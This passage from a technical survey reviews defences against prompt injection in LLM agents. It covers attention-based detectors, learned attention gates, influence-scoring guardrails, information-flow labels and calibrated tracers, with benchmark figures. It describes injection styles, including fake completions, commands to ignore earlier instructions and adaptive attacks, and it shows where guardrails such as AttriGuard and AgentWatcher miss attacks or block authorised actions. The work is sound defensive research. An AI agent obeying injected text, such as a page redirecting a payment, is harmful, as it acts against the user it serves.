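Against the base attack, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate fell from 64% to 21% and the false alarm rate from 13% to 6%. Against an attack that uses special characters such as line breaks to suggest a change of context, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.95.

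Attention Tracker already scored 0.98 to 1.00 on the other four attacks with the full context, so there was little room for improvement. These attacks include fake completions, which pretend that the user's task is finished, and commands to ignore earlier instructions. So length matters more than Hung and colleagues concluded, but mainly for injections that don't strongly distract the model. The experiment doesn't isolate length, though, because AttnTrace removes competing text as well as filler and keeps the segments most likely to contain the attack.

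The gain was larger for DataSentinel, a language model trained to detect injections. On its own, it flagged every long context, including the clean ones. When AttnTrace ran first, DataSentinel's false alarm rate fell from 100% to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack style.

Attribution before detection needs an output to trace, so an agent would have to draft a payment call and hold it while AttnTrace ran. That took about 20 seconds on contexts like these. The method may also miss an injection that the model ignored. The miss rates don't show how often this happens, because Wang, Geng and colleagues counted only successful attacks. Their experiment also used question answering over documents, so the gain on AgentDojo is unknown.

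### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Most tests of detectors count every injection as a positive case, whether or not the model obeys it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separated injections that the model followed from those it didn't, using two much newer models, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. Each model received 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 harmless ones. A language model judged that Qwen had followed the injection in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

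They compared Attention Tracker with four other methods. One of these, PIShield, trains a classifier to recognise injected prompts from the vector at the prompt's last token. The table gives the AUROC against the same harmless prompts.

| Model | Method | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6 | PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma 4 | Attention Tracker | 0.887 | 0.636 |
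| Gemma 4 | PIShield | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey argue that Attention Tracker does better on successful attacks because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. If so, the focus score measures the text's influence more than its presence. That would suit an operator trying to stop a bad payment, but not one trying to remove every poisoned page before another agent reads it. The wording of the attacks might also explain the result, since a forceful injection could both attract more attention and succeed more often.

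This result makes the failure on AgentDojo harder to interpret. Kawasaki and Lee did not separate attacks by outcome, so if their small models ignored many of the injections, some of the high focus scores may have correctly reflected attacks that had no influence. We can't tell from Gupta and Tembey's results how much this matters, because their prompts were easier for a detector. Each had a single request and a block of outside text under its own heading, with no tool calls or earlier turns.

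### Changing attention with learned gates

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that changes attention, whereas detectors only read it. This gives stronger evidence that attention helps determine whether a model follows an injection. The software around the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the prompt's template, and each attention head learns how much to attend to each kind. The defence doesn't try to recognise attacks.

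Heads of Security adds a term to the query-key score of each token $j$ before the softmax:

$$\tilde a_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \log \sigma(g_{c_t, c_j})\right)$$

Here $c_t$ and $c_j$ are the labels of the token where the head writes and the token it reads, and $g$ is a learned number for that pair of labels. $\sigma$ turns $g$ into a gate between 0 and 1. Because the softmax takes exponentials, adding $\log\sigma(g)$ multiplies the read token's weight by the gate before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

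Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the user's request and 0.7 to a web page. With gates of 0.9 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights become 0.27 and 0.07. After rescaling to sum to 1, the request gets 0.79 and the page 0.21. Equal gates would change nothing, because the rescaling would cancel them.

Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on pairs of responses to the same prompt, rewarding the response that followed the user over the one that followed an injection. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so for Llama-3.3-70B they trained only 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, a leading defence that fine-tunes the model.

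On AgentDojo, the gates cut the share of successful attacks on Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1% to 0.9%. The model completed 52.4% of user tasks under attack, up from 36.2%. SecAlign did better on user tasks, at 63.9%, but 2.1% of attacks succeeded.

The gates did especially well against adaptive attacks. Shilov and colleagues trained language models to write injections against particular targets and tested these attackers on InjecAgent. The best attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the undefended Llama, 82% against SecAlign and 1% against the gated model. However, an attack with full access to a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 50% of the time against the gated version, using about three times as much compute as it needed without the gates.

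With the learned gates, most heads attended less to untrusted text relative to trusted text, but a minority attended more. These differences between heads were important for the defence. In GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates with one reduction for all heads, which cut the weight of untrusted tokens to about a tenth before rescaling. This lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of tasks under attack. With the learned gates, it completed 59.6%, and attack success was 1.1%.

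The heads that attend more to untrusted text may help the model detect attacks. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. It flagged 11% of the injections without gates, 28% with only the minority heads' gates on, and 3% with all gates on. It followed fewer than 1% of the injections in every version. Suppressing attention to an injection can therefore stop the model from both following and reporting it, so an operator who wants a warning would need a separate detector.

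The gates can also suppress outside text that the agent needs. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes helpful instructions from outside sources, the gated Llama completed 18.3% of tasks with no attack, down from 33.7% without the gates. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a strict separation suits only text that the model should treat as data.

The gates don't solve the problem of lost labels in long sessions either. Shilov and colleagues normally count the model's own output as trusted, so the gates for untrusted text wouldn't apply to a note the agent had copied from Mallory's page.

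## Does tracing influence show whether it was authorised?

Tracing influence doesn't show whether the influence was authorised, because ordinary tasks can depend on outside text as heavily as attacks do. In an audit of 24 matched cases, an influence score moved towards "attack" every time a harmless detail came from a tool instead of the user. Some guardrails, which check an agent's actions before they run, try to address this by combining the measurement of influence with written rules, labelled examples of conflicting instructions, or a second run in which the commands in outside text are weaker.

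### What a correct tracer has to report

In the payment example, suppose the supplier record lists Alice's account number and the amount owed. If the agent pays Alice, both details come from the record, so a correct tracer reports the record as a strong influence. If the agent obeys the web page instead, it sends the amount from the record to Mallory's account. A correct tracer then reports both the record and the page, because each supplied part of the payment.

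The record's influence is legitimate in both payments and the page's influence is not, but the scores don't show which influence is legitimate. Leaving the record out to avoid a false alarm would only make the tracer less accurate.

Tracing each part of the call separately would help, because it could show that the amount came from the record and the account number from the page. But whether the page may supply an account number still depends on the user's request. If the user had asked the agent to pay whoever the page named, the trace would be the same, but the payment would be authorised.

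### The same action with a different source

Ahad and colleagues measured how an influence score shifts when only the source of a detail changes. They built 24 cases around four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. In one version of each case, the user's request contained a value that the action needed, such as Alice's account number. In another version, a legitimate tool returned the same value. The action, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same.

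The score they audited comes from CausalArmor, a guardrail based on removal rather than attention. It removes the user's request and the untrusted text in turn and measures how much support each gives the proposed action. The score is the difference:

$$M = s(\text{request}) - s(\text{untrusted text})$$

The score is the request's support minus the tool result's, and a lower score counts as a stronger sign of an attack. Suppose the request contains Alice's account number and has a support of 0.9, while the tool result has 0.2, giving a score of 0.7. If the number appears only in the tool result, the request's support might fall to 0.5 and the tool result's rise to 0.9, giving a score of −0.4. With a threshold of zero, the guardrail would flag a payment that the user authorised.

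Ahad and colleagues also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. They supplied these actions themselves rather than letting an agent choose them. The table compares the two changes, with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B as the scoring models.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift when the value moves from the user to a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
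| Cases that moved towards "attack" | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average shift when the action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases that moved towards "attack" | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases where the harmless change caused the larger shift | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Unauthorised actions scored lower on average, so the score contains information about attacks. But the harmless change moved the score about twice as far on average. This doesn't hold for every action, and for Gemma the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 of 24 cases.

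The shift also came almost entirely from the value whose source changed, which accounted for 99.7% of it for Llama and 96.4% for Gemma. For Llama, the request's support fell by 0.43 on average and the tool's support rose by 0.75, which together make up the shift of 1.18. So the score measured influence correctly, and the error is in treating it as a measure of permission.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of zero, Llama flagged 62.5% of authorised actions and 75.0% of unauthorised ones. Any threshold strict enough to flag no authorised actions caught at most 25.0% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

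The 24 cases are artificial, but ordinary tasks show a similar pattern. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 actions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The request had more support than the tool results for 75.0% of the actions where the user had supplied the needed value, and for 16.7% of those where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small and doesn't show how often the problem would occur in real use.

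CausalArmor's code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues had to rebuild its score from the published description. They checked that the rebuilt guardrail performed roughly as reported. In a separate test on 26 harmless actions, it intervened on 18 and rewrote 53 of 96 stretches of tool text. This took extra time, but the test didn't measure whether it caused any tasks to fail.

### What carries over to attention

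The direction of the shift should carry over to attention-based tracers, because a tracer's score for a source should rise with that source's influence. If Alice's account number appears only in the supplier record, the agent has to get it from there, so a tracer whose score for the record doesn't rise has missed a real influence.

The size of the shift may not carry over, because attention scores depend on how a method weights the attention heads. With some weightings, an unauthorised payment might shift the score more than a harmless lookup does. Ahad and colleagues didn't test this.

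Even then, an influence score would not reliably show whether the influence was authorised. Suppose a tracer gives the request a score of 0.3 and the tool result 0.7. The tool result may have supplied Alice's account number, or it may have replaced Alice with Mallory. The scores are the same either way, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

This argument applies to methods that give each source a single total. It doesn't rule out a method that reads each attention head separately, because some heads might respond differently to a fact than to a command, which experiments would need to test.

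### AlignSentinel: learning what a conflict looks like

*AlignSentinel* presents the strongest evidence that attention can show more than influence. Its classifier sorts tool results into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with no instruction. In the second class, for example, a grammar checker might tell a writing assistant to "simplify complex sentences". Many detectors would flag this as an injection because it is an instruction, even though it helps with the user's task.

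The classifier examines how the tool result attends to the user's request. For every pair of a token $i$ in the tool result $x$ and a token $j$ in the request $s$, it collects the attention weights from all heads in a vector $z_{ij}$. The better of its two versions passes every vector through a small network $f$ and then averages the results:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i \in x}\sum_{j \in s} f(z_{ij})$$

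A final layer turns $\bar h$ into a probability for each class. The other version averages the vectors first and so loses information about which heads act together. For example, two heads that attend strongly to the same pair of tokens can have the same averages as two heads that attend to different pairs.

To train and test the classifier, the researchers had GPT-4o write examples for 80 agents in eight areas, including coding, shopping and messaging. The test agents were not in the training data. On tool results, the better version of the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless texts and missed 2 to 3% of conflicting instructions. These are averages over the eight areas for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A separate breakdown by area gives lower error rates for Qwen3-8B, which don't match these averages. Attention Tracker missed between 1 and 49% of the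 conflicting instructions, depending on the area.

The classifier also did well on new material. When trained on four areas and tested on the other four, the better version flagged almost no harmless tool results for Qwen3-8B and missed at most 1% of attacks. It made almost no errors on the tool results in IHEval, a benchmark from other researchers. In most of its mistakes, it confused helpful instructions with plain information, which matters little for security.

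These results suggest that attention patterns can be used to separate conflicting instructions from helpful ones, at least in short, synthetic examples. But the reported tests don't include AgentDojo, where other attention-based classifiers did poorly unless they were trained on it. GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the main test data, so the classifier could have learned how GPT-4o phrases an injection.

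Conflicting instructions and unauthorised influence are also different things. In the refund dispute described earlier, the buyer misstates the authorised amount but gives no command. Purely factual tool results count as harmless in AlignSentinel's training data, so the classifier might let this claim through. It also classifies text before the agent acts, so it can flag a web page that has no effect on the payment.

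### AgentWatcher: attention selects, rules decide

Another approach uses attention only to find the important text and has a second model judge it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that works this way. It scores each context token by direct averaging of the attention from the proposed action. It then finds the ten-token window with the highest average and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, or 630 tokens in total. The guardrail selects passages this way because fixed segments can split an injected instruction.

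A monitor, a language model with 4 billion parameters, reads these passages together with a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as instructions to do extra work or attempts to control funds. Further rules protect ordinary tool use. For example, an instruction doesn't count as an injection if it leads to an action that the user's task requires. The monitor explains its decision and quotes any injection it finds.

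Attention plays no part in deciding whether an influence is legitimate. Wang and colleagues tested the monitor without the attention step by giving it the whole context. On AgentDojo, attack success stayed at 0 to 1%, and the share of completed tasks changed by only one percentage point. The attention step made more difference on a set of long code files. For plain injected instructions, attack success was 3% with the step and 10% without it. For a more elaborate attack on the same files, it was 2% with the step and 0% without it. The monitor and its rules therefore provide most of the protection, while attention mainly shortens the text the monitor reads.

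In its developers' own tests, AgentWatcher reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 22% to at most 1% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks, down from 73% without AgentWatcher. Results were similar for six other models, including closed ones, which AgentWatcher can work with because it can take its attention weights from a separate open model. Each check took about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions.

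Ahad and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks when attacks were present. On 200 inputs that used one of AgentDojo's stronger attacks, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but completed tasks also fell from 60% to 28%. These figures come from separate runs of the agent, so some of the difference could be chance. They don't contradict the results from Wang and colleagues, who measured completed tasks without attacks.

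The 24 matched cases suggest why tasks fail. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. It separated the two much better than CausalArmor's score did. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 actions of each kind.

AgentWatcher's prompt probably explains this result. It instructs the monitor to report any injection it finds, even if the agent's response correctly fulfils the user's task. If Mallory's page is among the selected passages, the monitor should raise an alarm even when the agent is about to pay Alice. That is sensible for finding poisoned pages, but the alarm doesn't show whether this payment should go ahead.

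In the setup Ahad and colleagues tested, an alarm cancelled the pending call and deleted the earlier tool results. The agent would then lose the supplier record as well as Mallory's page, and would have to look up Alice's account number again.

### AttriGuard: keeping the facts but weakening the commands

The removal test can't separate a needed fact from a command because it deletes both. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only the command. When the agent proposes a tool call, the guardrail reruns the agent on a rewritten copy of the outside text and checks whether the agent still proposes the call.

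A language model does the rewriting, turning structured snippets that resemble tool calls into ordinary sentences and direct address into reported statements. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The rewritten text should keep Alice's account number so the agent can still pay her, but the order to pay Mallory should no longer read as a command.

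He and colleagues define the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call with the original text and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is its probability when the text can supply facts but no longer steer the agent. If the payment to Alice has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, its control effect is 0.06. If the payment to Mallory has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, its control effect is 4.1. CausalArmor's score would be low for both payments if both depended heavily on tool text.

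AttriGuard doesn't calculate these probabilities, because closed models often don't provide them. Instead, it compares the original call with those from the second run, in three steps:

1. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
2. If the second run produces the same tool and the same details, AttriGuard lets the call through.
3. If only the details differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

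Both runs share the same history of actions, so small differences in planning don't build up between them. The agent acts on the original text and uses the rewritten copy only for checking. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the normal version.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced attack success to nearly zero for four models and four standard attacks. When there was no attack, adding AttriGuard lowered Llama-3.3-70B's task completion from 59.8% to 54.4% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 57.6% to 67.4%. It roughly tripled the running time. These results are evidence that influence tests can help with authorisation, but not that attention can, because AttriGuard needs no access to attention.

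### What the audit found for AttriGuard

Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on their 24 matched cases, ten times for each kind of action. It blocked more authorised actions than unauthorised ones:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Calls tested | 240 | 240 |
| Matched the second run exactly and passed | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
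| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions 10.8 points less often than authorised ones, with a 95% interval from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often. The interval is wide because the 240 calls come from only 24 cases. The audit therefore doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, and it gives no evidence that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised actions more often.

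The judge separated the two kinds of action to some extent, blocking 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached it, because the second run had produced exactly the same call. Ahad and colleagues couldn't establish whether the conflicting instruction caused these matches.

AttriGuard looked better when agents worked through whole tasks. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 tasks, five times in each condition. When the context contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The authorised outcome occurred in 54.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 67.1% with it, though that difference could be due to chance. They had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more authorised outcomes when outside text conflicted with the user than when it agreed,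 but they found the opposite.

After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, the agent still completed the authorised action in 12 cases. After it blocked nine authorised proposals, the agent never achieved the authorised outcome. In the tested version, a block could also cause AttriGuard to skip its next check. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, and a small code change fixed it in a controlled test.

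The usual measure of task success can miss such errors. In 13 of the 420 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's check even though the authorised outcome was lost. Testing whether a guardrail protects the user's wishes therefore requires examining the action itself, including who received the money.

### When permission is vague

Influence tests are weakest when the attacker's goal could fit within the user's request. He et al. gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the AttriGuard defence and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25 to 82% against the other defences they tested.

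Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. A remark that the site had more information was enough, without any command, because visiting it could plausibly help with the user's task. The agent chose to visit the site again in the second run for the same reason, so AttriGuard treated the visit as something the user wanted.

Explicit delegation removes the distinction. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item. He et al. excluded such cases from their tests, along with attacks that involve no tool call, which removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. They acknowledge that a test of what caused an action can't verify whether the delegated content is genuine.

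Rules can also cause false alarms. In one AgentWatcher example, the user had asked the agent to buy a pencil set, and Alice had sent a harmless email asking for a replacement light bulb. She included her login details and asked for the payment to go through her account. The monitor classified her request as an injection because it involved a purchase outside the user's task. Whether the agent may buy the light bulb depends on what the user has agreed with Alice, which cannot be determined from the attention weights or the text of the email.

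## What error rate can a tracer promise in use?

The strongest guarantee so far holds only on average. Developers can set Sightline to miss at most a chosen share of real influences, such as 1%, across programs similar to the ones they calibrated it on. The guarantee doesn't apply to each individual call or to a session of many steps, and it doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts to the tracer. These gaps matter most when software uses a tracer to decide which outputs to trust, because a missed influence can then let an attacker's text through.

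### Labels that only accumulate

Information-flow control labels every piece of data and passes the labels on as a system uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, the label-tracking system that Cai and colleagues compared with NeuroTaint. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Every output inherits the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels, so text that draws on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann and Bo may read one file, and Bo and Cy may read another, only Bo may read a summary of both.

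Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a payment only if every input to the decision to pay was trusted. In the payment example, the agent has read Mallory's web page, so its context is untrusted and the software blocks a payment to Mallory. The software does this however the page is worded, which is the main advantage over a detector.

But the software would also block a payment to Alice, even if the agent had ignored the page. This label creep gets worse as a session grows. *APPA* (2026) proves that each further read either leaves a session's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. Costa and colleagues measured task completion on AgentDojo without any attacks. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 93.3% of Slack tasks. With labels and policy checks, it completed 37.5% and 20.0%.

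### Dropping the labels of unused text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. With two labels, their method checks whether the trusted documents would have been enough on their own:

1. The model writes an output from the full context.
2. The software measures the perplexity of that output with and without the untrusted documents. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less likely.
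3. If leaving out the untrusted documents raises the perplexity by no more than a set tolerance, the model writes a new output from the trusted documents alone, and the software labels it trusted. Otherwise the original output stays, with the untrusted label.

Suppose the payment to Alice has a perplexity of 1.2 with Mallory's page in the context and 1.3 without it. The increase is within the tolerance of 0.2, so the agent writes the payment again without the page. Copies of the same text cause the removal test to miss influences, but they help here. If Alice's account number appears in both a trusted record and an untrusted email, the record is enough, so the payment doesn't need the email's label.

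The second run also protects against wrong estimates of influence. If the software wrongly decides that the page didn't matter, the new output may be worse, but it can't contain anything from the page. In tests on questions about pairs of news articles, the method wrongly dropped a needed label in 18.6 to 30.3% of the cases where it relaxed the label, depending on the model and on how the system retrieved the articles. The models were from the Llama 2 family, so current ones may do better. RTBAS has similar protection because it blanks out text before the model writes the call.

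In Sightline's proposed use, the software keeps the recorded output, without a second run, and removes the labels of segments that Sightline marks as unused. Security therefore depends on the tracer. If Sightline misses the page's influence on a payment to Mallory, the payment loses its untrusted label and the policy allows it. The opposite error is a spurious flow, where the tracer marks an unused segment as used. This can block a legitimate action, but it doesn't let an attack through.

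### Choosing the threshold from labelled cases

Xu and colleagues set Sightline's threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses labelled cases to limit the average miss rate. To keep it at or below a level $\alpha$, they do the following:

1. They collect $n$ groups of calls with known influences. Each group is one repository family (a repository and its copies).
2. From each group, they draw one call at random that has a real influence, then draw one of its real influences and record the tracer's score for it.
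3. They sort the $n$ scores and calculate $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. They use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. The tracer reports every segment that scores at least that much.

With 19 groups and a chosen level of 10%, $k$ is 0.10 × 20 = 2. If the lowest scores are −1.4, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold is the second lowest, −0.6. The tracer misses a real influence from a twentieth group only if its score is below −0.6, which would put it among the two lowest of all 20 scores. If the new group is a random draw from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the chance of a miss is 2/20, or 10%.

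Theorem 3.7 in the paper by Xu and colleagues gives a general bound of $k/(n+1)$ on the miss probability, which holds for any score, even a random one. But in this example, a random score would leave out only about 10% of the unused segments, whereas a good score would leave out most of them. Calibration therefore controls the misses, while the number of unnecessary labels the tracer can remove depends on its quality.

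Drawing one influence per group prevents a few programs from dominating the result. Calls from the same program often share a prompt template, so a tracer that misses an influence in one call will often miss similar ones in the others.

A strict limit needs many groups. At 1%, $k$ is zero with fewer than 99 groups, and the tracer then has to report everything.

### How much Sightline can prune at 1%

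Xu and colleagues repeatedly split their repository families at random, calibrating on about 1,000 and testing on the rest. With that many families, the threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest score. They also calibrated on 152 to 155 families from an older collection, where the formula gives the lowest score as the threshold. The table shows the share of spurious flows that each method pruned, as a range across four models.

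| Method | Calibrated on the same collection | Calibrated on the older collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 43.9–65.6% | 43.8–60.1% |
| AT2 | 1.1–37.7% | 7.2–38.4% |
| RTBAS | 14.7–29.4% | 12.2–36.1% |
| AttnTrace | 21.8–26.8% | 15.6–22.1% |
| Replacement | 15.0–22.2% | 0.3–15.7% |
| Removal test | 13.2–18.9% | 0.3–16.8% |
| ContextCite | 14.6–18.8% | 0.5–6.9% |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 0.6–12.1% | 3.1–22.1% |

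When calibrated on the same collection, every method missed about 1% of real influences, as the theorem predicts. Sightline pruned 1.6 to 2.6 times as many spurious flows as the best rival on each model. GIF pruned 0.6 to 1.3% of spurious flows on three of the models, about what random scores would achieve. It scores many real influences on confident outputs near zero, so the threshold has to be set so low that almost everything is above it.

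Sightline's lead is large, but the absolute benefit for these programs is modest because most segments influenced the output. Suppose 130 of 1,000 segments are unused, which is close to the share in the data. Sightline would correctly remove 57 to 85 labels. If it also missed 1% of the other 870 segments, it would wrongly remove about nine. At the same rates, in an agent session with more unused text, it would correctly remove more labels for each one it wrongly removed.

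### What an average leaves open

A method's miss rate can be much higher for some kinds of output than its average. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues calibrated each method to miss 5% of all real influences. On the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10.1%, the removal test 18.5% and GIF 27.4%. This is a concern for security because confident outputs are common.

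Calibrating each fifth separately fixes this problem. At a level of 1%, Sightline's average miss rate stayed between 0.73% and 0.94% in every fifth, and it still pruned 42.5 to 61.0% of spurious flows. But a developer has to know which groups to separate. The miss rate could also differ between emails and web pages, or between payments and calendar entries, and an overall average wouldn't show the difference.

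The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an operator who calibrates once may get a true miss rate above it. With 1,000 independent families and a nominal rate of 1%, the true miss rate would fall between about 0.5% and 1.6% in nine out of ten calibrations. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of a true miss rate above 1% to at most 10%. With 1,000 families, that threshold is the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, this kind of threshold reduced Sightline's pruning to 33.7–58.0%. With only 153 families, even using the lowest score as the threshold leaves a 21% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%.

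The 1% limit on the miss rate assumes that the calls in use come from the same population as the calibration calls. Sightline's miss rate stayed near 1% when the calibration data came from the older collection, so it tolerates some change. However, both collections consisted of ordinary open-source programs. An attacker can deliberately choose text that differs from the calibration cases, and the 1% limit is then not guaranteed.

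### Removing labels in an agent's sessions

Xu and colleagues also tested label removal on recorded AgentDojo sessions in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack. They compared the methods on 120 tool-call turns from 106 sessions, with 517 pairs of an input segment and a call. They treated each session as one group and calibrated at 5%. At 1%, the methods could not have removed any labels, because five-fold splitting leaves at most about 85 sessions for calibration.

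Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep at a per-session miss rate of 3.9%. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and none of the other six methods removed more than 15.7%. Sightline also detected calls that carried out an attack better, with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.447 to 0.736 for the other methods.

Removing half of the label creep can unblock far fewer than half of the calls, because one remaining untrusted label is enough to block a call. The calls had about four input segments each. If a call had four unused untrusted segments, and each label had an independent 50% chance of removal, all four labels would be removed only 6% of the time. The replay measured labels rather than completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much more work the agent could have done.

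The policy blocked side-effecting calls, such as payments, that carried an untrusted label. With Sightline's labels, it blocked all 34 attack calls, both when every tool output counted as untrusted and when only the injected ones did. The second test is harder because a label from a harmless tool output can't block the call by accident.

Having no failures in 34 attack calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. If 8.4% of attack calls got through on average, a run of 34 independent calls would still have no failures about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 attack calls without a failure. The 34 calls also came from one small model on one benchmark, so they may be less varied than 34 independent attacks.

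The test doesn't separate the methods well either. When only the injected outputs counted as untrusted, AT2, GIF and the removal test let through an average of 0.3 to 1.0 of the 34 calls. Keeping every label would also have blocked all 34. The zero shows only that removing half of the label creep did not visibly weaken protection in this sample.

### From one call to a whole session

Small error rates add up when a label has to survive many steps. Suppose the influence of Mallory's page passes through ten steps, such as notes and summaries, before the payment. If the tracer independently misses the influence 1% of the time at each step, the chance of losing the label somewhere is

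$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or about 10%. Over 50 steps it would be 39%. At the 3.9% miss rate from the agent replay, ten steps would be enough to lose the label about a third of the time.

Real misses may not be independent. If a tracer is less accurate on one kind of text, it may miss that text at several steps of the same session, which would bring the chance of at least one miss in ten steps below 10%. That chance can't exceed 10% as long as the miss rate at each step is 1%. To keep it at or below 1% over ten steps, a developer could calibrate each step at 0.1%, but this requires at least 999 groups, and the lower threshold would prune fewer spurious flows.

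*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. A source with little influence would then get a low value instead of no label. The policy would still need a cut-off for blocking a payment, and that cut-off would have its own error rate.

False alarms also add up over a long session. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool results, a session with 500 of them will produce 25 false alarms on average. Reducing that average to one would require a rate of 0.2%. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests cause fatigue, so asking the user to confirm each flagged action could make matters worse.

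Label pruning at Sightline's current level falls well short of that. Calibrated at 1%, it leaves 34 to 56% of spurious flows in place, which would mean roughly 170 to 280 unnecessary labels for 500 unused tool results. These labels matter only when they reach a call that the policy restricts, but one can be enough to stop a payment.

### Fixing permissions outside the model

FIDES reduces label creep without estimating influence. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. For example, if a user asks the model to forward their latest emails to a colleague, it can choose the tool and the recipient from the trusted request alone, and FIDES then inserts the emails.

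For tasks that require reading, FIDES gives the text to a separate, quarantined language model that can't call tools. The developer can restrict the model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes or no can still be wrong, but it can't carry an instruction to pay Mallory. The policy may therefore allow actions based on such an answer but not on free text from the same source.

*SPA* (2026) applies a similar rule to plans. The quarantined model's output inherits the labels of everything the model read, and any step that runs only because of untrusted data inherits that data's labels. An attacker therefore can't get untrusted text labeled as trusted by having the quarantined model rewrite it.

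On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against the versions with policy checks. The zero count for FIDES depends on a manual review, because AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes. Costa and colleagues also labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks target. An operator wouldn't know those fields in advance, and a wrong label would break the protection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list FIDES as an unrefereed preprint in their survey and advise extra caution about findings on this kind of enforcement.

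The protection lowers task completion. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments with no attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, the version with simple labels and policy checks completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES improved most over the simple version on Slack tasks, where completion rose from 20.0% to 47.6%. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41%, compared with 73% for the simple version, because GPT-4o often used the variables badly.

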